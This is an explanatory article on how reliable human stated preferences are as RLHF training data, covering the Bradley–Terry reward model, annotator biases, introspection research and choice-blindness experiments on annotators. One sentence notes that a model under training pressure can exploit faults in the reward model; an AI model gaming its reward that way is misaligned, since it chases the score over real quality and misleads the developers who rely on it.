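# How reliable human self-reports of preference are as a training signal

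## What does feedback training assume about a stated preference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same request and says which is better. Developers use many such judgments to build a numerical measure of quality, then train the model to score well on it. Each judgment is a stated preference, meaning what a person says they prefer when asked, as opposed to what they do. Psychologists, survey researchers and economists were studying such answers, and the errors in them, long before anyone trained a language model on them. How much those errors matter for training depends on what RLHF assumes a stated preference is, and its mathematics makes that assumption fairly explicit.

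### From a choice to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes a three-stage pipeline. Developers first take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. Good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or tact have no single correct answer to copy. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so in the next stage people called annotators compare answers. Each recorded judgment is called a label.

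The survey takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Training uses only the question, the two answers and which one the person preferred.

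Some interfaces also record how strong a preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers still reduced each answer to a binary signal before training. Lambert also warns that a "chosen" response is only better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong.

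Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Nobody observes the true reward of a response, so they infer it from choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

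The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow the difference in reward. If option A's reward is 1 higher than option B's, an annotator picks A 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, and 88% at β = 2. Widening the reward gap has the same effect as raising β, because the formula contains only their product.

| β | Chance of picking the better response, reward gap of 1 | Same, reward gap of 3 |
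|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P over the labels. If the model scores A above B by 1, with β at 1, −log P is 0.31 for a label that picks A and 1.31 for one that picks B, so an unexpected label changes the scores more than an expected one. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the average is lowest when the gap is about 1. If 62 do, it is lowest at about 0.5. The size of the fitted difference therefore depends on how often annotators pick the less popular response, and if none did, the data would set no upper limit on it. Only differences between rewards matter, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

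In the last stage the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores higher. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since a model under this pressure can find responses that exploit faults in the reward model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model and trains on the labels directly. Its derivation rests on the same Bradley–Terry formula, so anything the formula gets wrong about people carries over. (Writers on DPO also use the letter β for the weight of the penalty, which is a different quantity.)

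### The assumptions behind the formula

Fitting this formula to labels assumes, among other things, that each person who supplied them has a preference to report and that a single number per response can represent it. The classic justification is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that essentially none of these conditions hold for annotators, whose preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the material is complex. Lambert asserts this more than demonstrates it, but psychologists have considerable evidence that people often form a preference only when asked.

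Cyclic preferences are the easiest of these failures to show mathematically. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 70 to 30. No three reward values can reproduce that pattern. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50-50 split for each pair, so it misses a strong regularity in the data.

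Choices that contain no circles can still fail to fit the formula. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the formula fits a set of choice probabilities only if each response can be given a positive number so that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A has to beat C by 6 to 1. Where real choices break this rule, training moves toward the closest set of probabilities that obeys it, with closeness weighted toward the pairs that appear more often in the data. Two teams could therefore ask the same people about the same responses, pair the responses differently, and end up with different rewards.

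Developers also assume that the question on the screen elicits the preference they want to measure. Annotators work under instructions, time pressure and some ambiguity. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may pick a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward a false answer for sounding confident. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds fatigue, differences in expertise and disagreement about values, and treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a more complicated process. That interpretation seems right, because an approximation can be good enough for ranking responses and still be a poor account of why people chose as they did.

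The fitting procedure treats every label as independent, as though each came from a different person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence, with no annotator effects, among the formula's conditions that often fail in practice. A thousand labels from ten people who share a habit contain less information than a thousand labels from a thousand people, but they count the same in the fit.

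Liu and colleagues write the standard formula without β, which amounts to setting β at 1 for every annotator and every item. But annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and the same annotator may be dependable on some kinds of prompt and careless on others. Suppose half of a group has β = 2 and the other half β = 0.5. On a pair with a true gap of 1, the group picks the better response 75% of the time, and a fit that assumes β = 1 gives a gap of 1.1. On a pair with a true gap of 3, the group picks the better response 91% of the time, and the fit gives 2.3. The fit preserves the order, but a gap three times as large now looks only about twice as large. Some researchers have built reward models in which β varies with the person or the kind of prompt.

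Letting β vary helps when annotators agree about what is good but differ in how carefully they judge it, and it doesn't help much when they want different things. Pooling many evaluators' comparisons produces one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how the fit combines their comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference".

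### Random error, systematic error and what a label leaves out

The formula accounts only for random error, which varies from one occasion to the next and cancels out when one averages many labels. Systematic error goes in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. A kitchen scale can have both. If the display jumps about by a few grams, averaging twenty weighings of the flour nearly solves the problem. If the scale is badly zeroed and reads 15 grams heavy, the average is still 15 grams too heavy. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it captures what it is meant to capture. A scale with a steady display and a bad zero is very reliable but not valid as a measure of the flour's weight.

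The arithmetic for labels is similar. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, a single annotator picks the worse response 38% of the time, but the majority of a hundred independent annotators picks the better one about 99% of the time. Now suppose that extra length sways annotators as much as 1.5 units of reward would, and that the shorter response is better by 1. At β = 1, each annotator picks the longer, worse response 62% of the time, and collecting more labels only makes the reward model more likely to score the worse response higher. A developer who sees only the labels finds a split of about 62 to 38 in both cases. Asking the same annotators again would not expose the error in the second case, because they would still favor the longer response.

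Validity also depends on what the label is supposed to measure. The person who preferred the answer about Ramaphosa saw two responses that differed in accuracy, length and caution, and the label does not record which of these mattered. If asked for a reason, the person might say that the answer was correct, but that is a second report, and it could be mistaken even if the choice was sincere. The person might also prefer something different after checking the facts or considering whether an assistant should hedge every answer about politics. Economists have drawn similar distinctions. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice is not the same thing as preference, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. Lambert cites both as limits on what utility theory can support.

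Researchers need different evidence to test a choice, a reason and a reflective judgment. They can test a choice by asking again or by swapping the order of the responses. To test a reason, they have to know independently what drove the choice, which usually means manipulating that factor. They have no record to check a reflective judgment against, so the closest they can get is to give people time and information and see whether their answers change. Standard RLHF uses only the choice, although the hope that it will align models with human values mostly concerns reflective judgments. Written critiques from annotators would carry more information, but they are harder to collect, and according to Lambert, developers do not often use them extensively.

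### Where human comparisons are still in use

Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

The move away from human judgment is clearest in mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answer. Developers train on the result of the check, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Liu and colleagues regard these verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF rather than a replacement, because the rewards capture a narrow notion of quality and don't measure tone, style or helpfulness. Programs can also produce comparisons without human raters by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

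Developers have turned to written principles and AI judges for qualities that no program can check. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own responses using a list of principles. An AI evaluator then picks the better of two responses, and its picks serve as labels. A chapter summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, describes a later extension to rubrics, which turn the criteria for a particular task into something close to a checkable score. AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, and Liu and colleagues report results in which AI labels match human labels on summarisation and dialogue. But an AI judge is a proxy for the probability that a person would prefer one response to another. Developers still need human comparisons to test how good a proxy it is, and errors in those comparisons become errors in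 the test.

AI-generated data has replaced human data most in example answers. According to the chapter on synthetic data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stronger models now write better examples than most people can provide at scale. For preference data, academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Their willingness to pay for it is some evidence that it adds something the academic studies don't detect, though it may also reflect caution or habit.

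Company documents from 2026 fit this mixed picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, while post-training aims for behaviour in line with the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, without stating how much of it came from people. It also states that the company may train on chats that users have flagged with the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers synthetic data and data that vendors and experienced professionals created, but does not mention preference comparisons, so their role in that model is unclear. Google Cloud offers customers training on pairs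 of preferred and dispreferred responses, and its *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends this for subjective preferences that are hard to define with specific labels.

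## Can people tell what drives their choices?

Someone who has just picked one of two responses can usually give a reason. Developers could use these reasons as written critiques, as criteria for a rubric, or as weights that set how much accuracy counts relative to tone. These uses mostly assume that people know what drove their choices, which psychologists have debated since the 1970s. Current evidence suggests that people are often good at reporting how much weight they gave to features they could see and were thinking about, but poor at noticing influences such as the order of the options.

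### The case against introspection

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On their account, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering how they made it. This inference feels to them like introspection. The explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

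They found their best-known evidence by accident, while trying without success to sway people with the smell of garments. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers also found a position effect among 378 people who judged four different nightgowns, so the effect can occur even when the options differ.

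People also named causes that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some of them got a version without the description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who read it thought it had increased the impact.

Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a more systematic test. They had women read a job applicant's file and varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each fact had affected each rating. The reported effects correlated 0.94 with the real ones for intelligence, but −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Other women,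 who guessed how such facts would affect them without seeing the file, were about as accurate on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common-sense theories. People generally know that academic credentials bear on intelligence, but few suspect that expecting to meet someone makes them rate that person more kindly.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. Some shoppers, they acknowledged, may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. They expected people to be right whenever the real cause was easy to notice and plausible, and to make the worst errors about what they called the mechanics of judgment, which include order, position and contrast with whatever came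 just before. Annotators encounter all of these when they read pairs of responses for hours.

### What the critics dispute

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had made their position impossible to refute with evidence, and had defined causes so that people could not have access to them. They also objected to the statistical tests, and when they reanalyzed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They thought researchers should ask under what conditions people have such access. Each reader in the applicant study also saw only one version of the file, so the researchers could calculate only average effects across readers. They would have counted a woman as mistaken if she correctly reported that the spilled coffee bothered her more than it bothered most readers.

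*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) discusses Smith and Miller's argument about the stockings. Shoppers tend to look at one pair after another, from left to right. Suppose their rule is to prefer the current pair if it is no worse than the one before. If the pairs are identical, they will choose the last one, on the right. A shopper who then cites quality is describing the rule correctly, and position affected the choice only by setting the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that decision. Nisbett and Wilson did not ask whether the shoppers were comparing the pairs in sequence, as they would have had to do to establish an unconscious influence.

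The dispute continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection. On the other side, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influence, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much of it there is.

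In the stockings case, the critics argue persuasively that shoppers knew the rule they were following, but the shoppers could still be wrong that the right-hand pair was better. If annotators slightly favour whichever response they read last, the labels will be biased towards that response whether or not the influence counts as unconscious. If asked for their reasons, the annotators would mostly mention quality rather than reading order.

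People can make a wrong choice and explain it accurately, or make a right one and explain it wrongly. Suppose an annotator compares two replies to someone who has lost a job, picks the warmer one and says she chose it because it was better organised. If she does prefer warmth in such a reply, her label is right but her explanation is wrong. Another annotator misremembers a date and wrongly rejects the response that had it right, but accurately reports that the date was his reason. Poor explanations are weak evidence of poor labels, and a convincing explanation doesn't show that a label is sound. People will even give reasons for a choice they didn't make if an experimenter secretly swaps it for the one they did.

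### Comparing stated weights with actual choices

A fairer test of self-knowledge uses many decisions by one person. Researchers estimate from the decisions how much weight the person gave each factor, then compare the estimates with the weights the person reports. Early results were discouraging. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, which Newell and Shanks review, the correlation between stated and estimated weights was only 0.34.

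Newell and Shanks suspect that such figures partly reflect how the researchers asked. Participants typically gave a single set of ratings after a long series of judgments, and some may have rated how much a factor matters in general rather than how much they had used it. Doctors did better when they only had to recognise their own weighting. Ten months after making prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients, they picked the three charts out of 12 that looked most like how they had weighted the factors. Their own chart was among the three about half the time, compared with a quarter by chance. In another experiment, people rated their reliance on each factor after every prediction, and those ratings correlated strongly with the weights the researchers estimated.

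Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran the largest and most careful test of this kind. Their five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes for each. In two studies the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

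The textbook way to make such a choice is to give each option a value

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9$$

where each x is the option's standing on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of that attribute, between −1 and 1. The person then picks the option with the higher value. People often simplify, and Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. A person may decide on a single attribute, so that one weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. A person may count every attribute considered equally, or may look only at which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Combining these gave six possible shortcut methods besides the textbook one. The researchers fitted the models to each person's choices and compared the results with that person's own account of the weights and the shortcuts.

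| Choices | Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | Same, leaving out people who used one attribute | Share who reported the best-fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

People were good at reporting how much weight they gave each attribute. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute and needed only to name it to score a perfect correlation, but excluding them lowers the average correlations only slightly. People were less accurate about their method of choosing. Between a third and a half described it correctly, two to three times the one in six that Morris and colleagues expected from guessing.

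The observers made no choices themselves. Each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to infer that person's weights and method, and was paid a bonus for accuracy, which the choosers were not. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, or roughly 0.63 and 0.32. So people knew something about their own choices that the observers could not infer. This knowledge may not have come from introspection in the strict sense, because someone who already knows that she hates small homes could report a high weight on size without having observed herself choosing. Morris and colleagues think such prior knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't rule it out.

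The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them, and senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it. Those included people's ratings of their own self-awareness, so a developer could not find the annotators with good insight by asking them.

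### Why the results differ

Better measurement explains some of the gap between these results and the older ones. Earlier studies assumed that everyone used the textbook weighted sum, which fitted only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants. Fitting the wrong model to someone's choices makes an accurate report look inaccurate. With a hundred choices per person, researchers can also estimate each person's own weights, which was not possible in the job-applicant study.

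Morris and colleagues probably reached different findings from Nisbett and Wilson mainly because they asked about different influences. Morris and colleagues asked about labelled attributes that people had to read to make a choice. They shuffled the order of the attributes and options and didn't ask about the effect of position, and nothing they found suggests that people would have noticed one. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would accurately report conspicuous, plausible causes. The new results do contradict their stronger claim that people know no more about the causes of their choices than onlookers do.

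Annotators are less well placed than the people choosing homes to notice what drives their choices, because they don't get a table that scores each response for accuracy, length and confidence of tone. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that most real choices do not come in tables, and that people may find an attribute's influence harder to notice when it isn't stated explicitly. The result for films may be the better guide, since plot, dialogue and cinematography are overlapping judgments of quality, as clarity and helpfulness are. The correlation between reported and fitted weights for films was 0.57, which means reported weights account for about a third of the variation in fitted ones.

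Self-image can also bias reports in a consistent direction. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, a preprint by Ryan Carlson and colleagues covering five experiments and 2,191 people, compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. The reports tracked the choices closely, were more accurate than observers' inferences, and shifted when the researchers shifted people's preferences. But people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. An annotator who believes accuracy should come first but in practice rewards charm might misreport in much the same way, though the experiments did not test this.

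### Asking for reasons can change the preference

The studies so far asked people to explain a choice after making it. Asking beforehand may change the choice itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already judged. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who had written about their major and 0.11 for those who had analysed the jams. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysing reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, which people then weigh too heavily.

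In their other experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices that matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. Evaluating many attributes tended to make the options seem more alike.

The jam experiment is well known, but direct replications are hard to find, and its groups of about 25 students give only a rough idea of the size of the effect. The course experiment supports it but comes from the same researchers. Newell and Shanks raise further doubts in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded*. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so their memories of the taste may have blurred. The reasons they gave also closely matched their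 own ratings, which suggests that they knew what those ratings were based on.

Agreement with experts is also a doubtful standard for liking, because a student may enjoy a jam that experts rate poorly. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) grant that a changed attitude is not necessarily worse and might be better informed, though they suspect that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. For anyone collecting labels, the safer conclusion is that an interface that asks people to write out their reasons first may change the preference they state.

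### Which feedback depends on introspection

A bare choice depends least on self-knowledge, because an annotator can choose well without knowing why. The choice can still be wrong, but faulty self-knowledge doesn't add to the error. If the features of the responses vary enough, a developer can also estimate each feature's weight from the choices, as Morris and colleagues did, without asking annotators to state it.

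Asking people how much each feature matters to them relies directly on introspection. The evidence that they can answer accurately is strongest when the features are few, named and in plain view, and when the question comes soon after the choice. Newell and Shanks describe studies of hypothetical car purchases in which most people chose the car that their own importance ratings predicted. There is much less reason to trust an annotator's estimate of how much length or a confident tone influenced a long series of judgments.

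Annotators' written reasons usually mix statements about the response, such as "The second answer gives the wrong year", with statements about their own minds, such as "I chose the first because it was warmer". Anyone can check the first kind, whatever drove the choice. For the second kind, Small and Cook's *Using Interviews to Understand Why* lists ways in which people's accounts of their motives go wrong in interviews, including faulty recall and biases towards naming reasonable-sounding motives and towards naming only one. Nisbett and Wilson thought that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say how much weight they gave each factor partly because their training had taught them how much to give. An annotator who cites the guidelines may likewise be remembering them rather than reporting what drove the choice.

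Rubrics depend on introspection mainly when someone writes them. Checking whether a response cites a source takes little self-knowledge, but people need a good deal of it to decide from their own preferences which criteria matter and how much. An overall impression can also affect scores on vaguer criteria. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him affected these ratings, and those who saw the cold version insisted that they disliked him because of his looks and accent. An annotator who already likes a response could similarly score it highly for clarity, then sincerely give clarity as the reason for preferring it.

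## What does choice blindness show about a recorded preference?

When an experimenter secretly swaps the option someone chose for the one they rejected, many people raise no objection and give reasons for preferring it. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden named this choice blindness, and *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work on introspection. In 2026 a researcher tried it on people doing an annotation task, who let 91% of the swaps pass. The swaps came after the annotators had chosen, so that figure is not an error rate for training data. The experiments are better evidence of how well people check a record of their choice, and how far to trust the reasons they give for it.

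### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment, in which 120 students looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. Some students had two seconds to look, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. On some trials, the experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and asked the student to explain the choice while looking at it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead of the chosen one.

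Students objected at once to only 13% of the swaps. Interviews afterwards revealed that they had noticed more, though later accounts differ on how many. The University of Central Florida's *Thinking and Intelligence* adds about 10 percentage points, while *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) gives a final total of 30%. Most students who noticed blamed a technical error. A British Psychological Society summary reports that explanations of swapped choices were no less detailed, confident or emotionally engaged than explanations of real ones. Some students named features that only the swapped face had, and others mentioned features it lacked.

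Preferences between strangers' faces matter little to most people, so the Lund group also tested moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree) on a two-page survey. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues such as government surveillance of e-mail. When participants folded the first page behind the clipboard, a lightly glued slip of paper came off it and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should forbid mass surveillance now appeared to have agreed that it should permit it. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed. Before each explanation, the experimenter restated the apparent position to avoid misunderstanding.

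People immediately corrected 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues. Including cases where people said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, the totals were 44% and 50%. People were less likely to let a reversal pass when their original rating was at the very end of the scale, but they still let 31% of those reversals pass. In all, 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original view, according to the unanimous judgment of three raters who did not know the original ratings.

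Careless reading can't explain those cases, because people had to take in the reversed statement to argue for it. But people can defend a position to a friendly stranger for a minute without holding it, and the experiment didn't test which view they would act on.

### How much the rate varies

People have reported from about a tenth of the swaps to most of them, depending on the experiment. Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas in *Magic at the Marketplace*, and people detected no more than half of the swaps, even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. By contrast, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85%.

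The share of altered choices that people question also depends on when it is measured. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, showed 119 people films of staged crimes and asked them to identify the culprit from photographs. Two days later the participants had to justify their decisions, some of which the researchers had altered. Participants questioned 19% of the altered decisions immediately and 61% by the end of the session. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version of the face experiment in Singapore and got a result close to the original.

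| What people chose or rated | Swaps reported at once | At once or afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% | 23–30% |
| Faces on a screen (Taya and colleagues) | 17% | no comparable figure |
| Culprits, two days later (Sagana and colleagues) | 19% | 61% |
| Moral principles (Hall and colleagues) | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues (Hall and colleagues) | 49% | 50% |
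| Colour photographs (Grassi and colleagues) | 56% | 92% |
| Faces on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 60% | 72% |

In two of these experiments, participants compared women's faces on a screen. They reported 17% of swaps at once in Singapore and 60% in Germany. Participants in Singapore looked at each pair for three seconds, typed their explanations, and saw five swaps in 20 trials. Those in Germany looked at each pair for five seconds, saw eight swaps in 30 trials, and looked at the swapped face for another five seconds before explaining their choice aloud. The participants in Singapore were also mostly ethnically Chinese and judged white faces, which may have been harder for them to remember. The experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but their results show that no single number describes how often people notice a swap.

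### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

All of these rates depend on people speaking up. Grassi and colleagues tested whether people notice more than they report. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs. After each of eight choices, the computer swapped in the rejected photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. After the experimenters revealed the trick, participants looked at a sheet showing all the pairs and marked those they thought the computer had swapped. Including these, they reported 92.1% of the swaps. On average, each participant wrongly marked fewer than one pair.

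Ten participants said nothing about the swaps during the experiment, but later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Most of those who had reported only some swaps said they had suspected that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault.

But some people could have worked out the answer only when asked. Someone who remembers explaining why she chose one photograph, and now sees that she likes the other much better, can infer a swap that she missed at the time. The pupil measurements help here because pupils widen when people are surprised. They widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not the person objected. To show that this widening is a sign of noticing, the researchers would need to compare it with the widening after swaps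 that people missed. But their first experiment yielded usable recordings, from 11 participants, of only 16 swaps that people neither reported nor identified later.

The second experiment, in which 23 people judged black-and-white faces, gave less clear results. Participants reported 59.8% of the swaps at once and 71.7% at once or afterwards. They later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at once, compared with 83% for the colour photographs. Their pupils widened even at swaps they never identified. They may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, as Grassi and colleagues are inclined to think, or pupils may respond to a mismatch the person is unaware of.

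On balance, the experiments show that when the options are memorable, much apparent choice blindness is people noticing the swap but not reporting it. With unfamiliar faces, some people probably do miss the swap, or at least forget what they chose. Grassi and colleagues warn that people may have different reasons for keeping quiet when an experimenter uses a card trick. But annotators work on computers, where a wrong click or a software fault is an obvious explanation for an odd page.

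### Swapping annotators' choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the kind of task that produces training data. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of human comparisons, reading the context and both responses side by side before selecting the better one. On half of the trials, a new page appeared less than a second later with a single response, described as the one they had selected, and a request to justify the choice in writing. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected.

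Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. But nine of those 39 described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end. Together with the 11 who had objected at least once, 20 participants, or 40%, showed some awareness of the swapping.

Wu also had AI raters identify which response each justification described, and had their classifications checked by hand. In 21% of the swaps, people described the response on the screen. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to share a name with the planet Venus. The screen showed a cruder answer that confused the two, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". In 34.5% of the swaps, the justification fitted the response the person had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen. In another 35.5%, the justification was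 too vague to match to either response, such as "Good response. I like it".

Wu's participants therefore wrote about their real choice more often than about the swapped one. Some may have noticed the swap and carried on, while others may have written from memory without reading the page closely.

### Why 91% is not a flip rate

The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the annotator's preference. The 91% doesn't measure this, because Wu's participants had already made their selections when the swaps happened, and the figure would be the same if every selection had been right. An annotator could choose perfectly and still miss every swap by ignoring the next page, or could click at random, with a flip rate of 50% on pairs with a clear preference, and catch every swap by remembering each click.

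Ordinary platforms save a person's original selection, which Wu's swap doesn't change. Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether silent participants noticed the swap, because the platform collects only labels and gets the same corrupted signal either way. That would be true if the platform saved the response on the second page as the person's choice. On an ordinary platform, unreported swaps would flip labels only if a software fault made the same swap in real data. If such a fault affected 1% of labels and annotators didn't report 91% of those cases, it would flip about 0.9% of the dataset. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels to test how much damage flipped labels do, but the swaps give no estimate of how many labels are flipped in practice.

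The page design also made participants likely to stay silent. It showed one response with no A or B label, so participants had to remember the wording of two unfamiliar texts to be sure something was wrong. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses on screen. A participant who suspected something could easily have blamed a misclick. Wu also accepted only Prolific workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, and some may have worried that complaining would put theirs at risk.

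Other evidence suggests that people can keep a preference even when they don't report a change to the record of it. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale, then showed them their ratings with three altered by three points. Participants objected to 40.5% of the changes. When the researchers later revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, people gave exactly their original rating for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of those they had caught, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered rating in under 3% of cases. Some who gave their original rating may have judged the face afresh instead of remembering, but they would then have made the same judgment twice.

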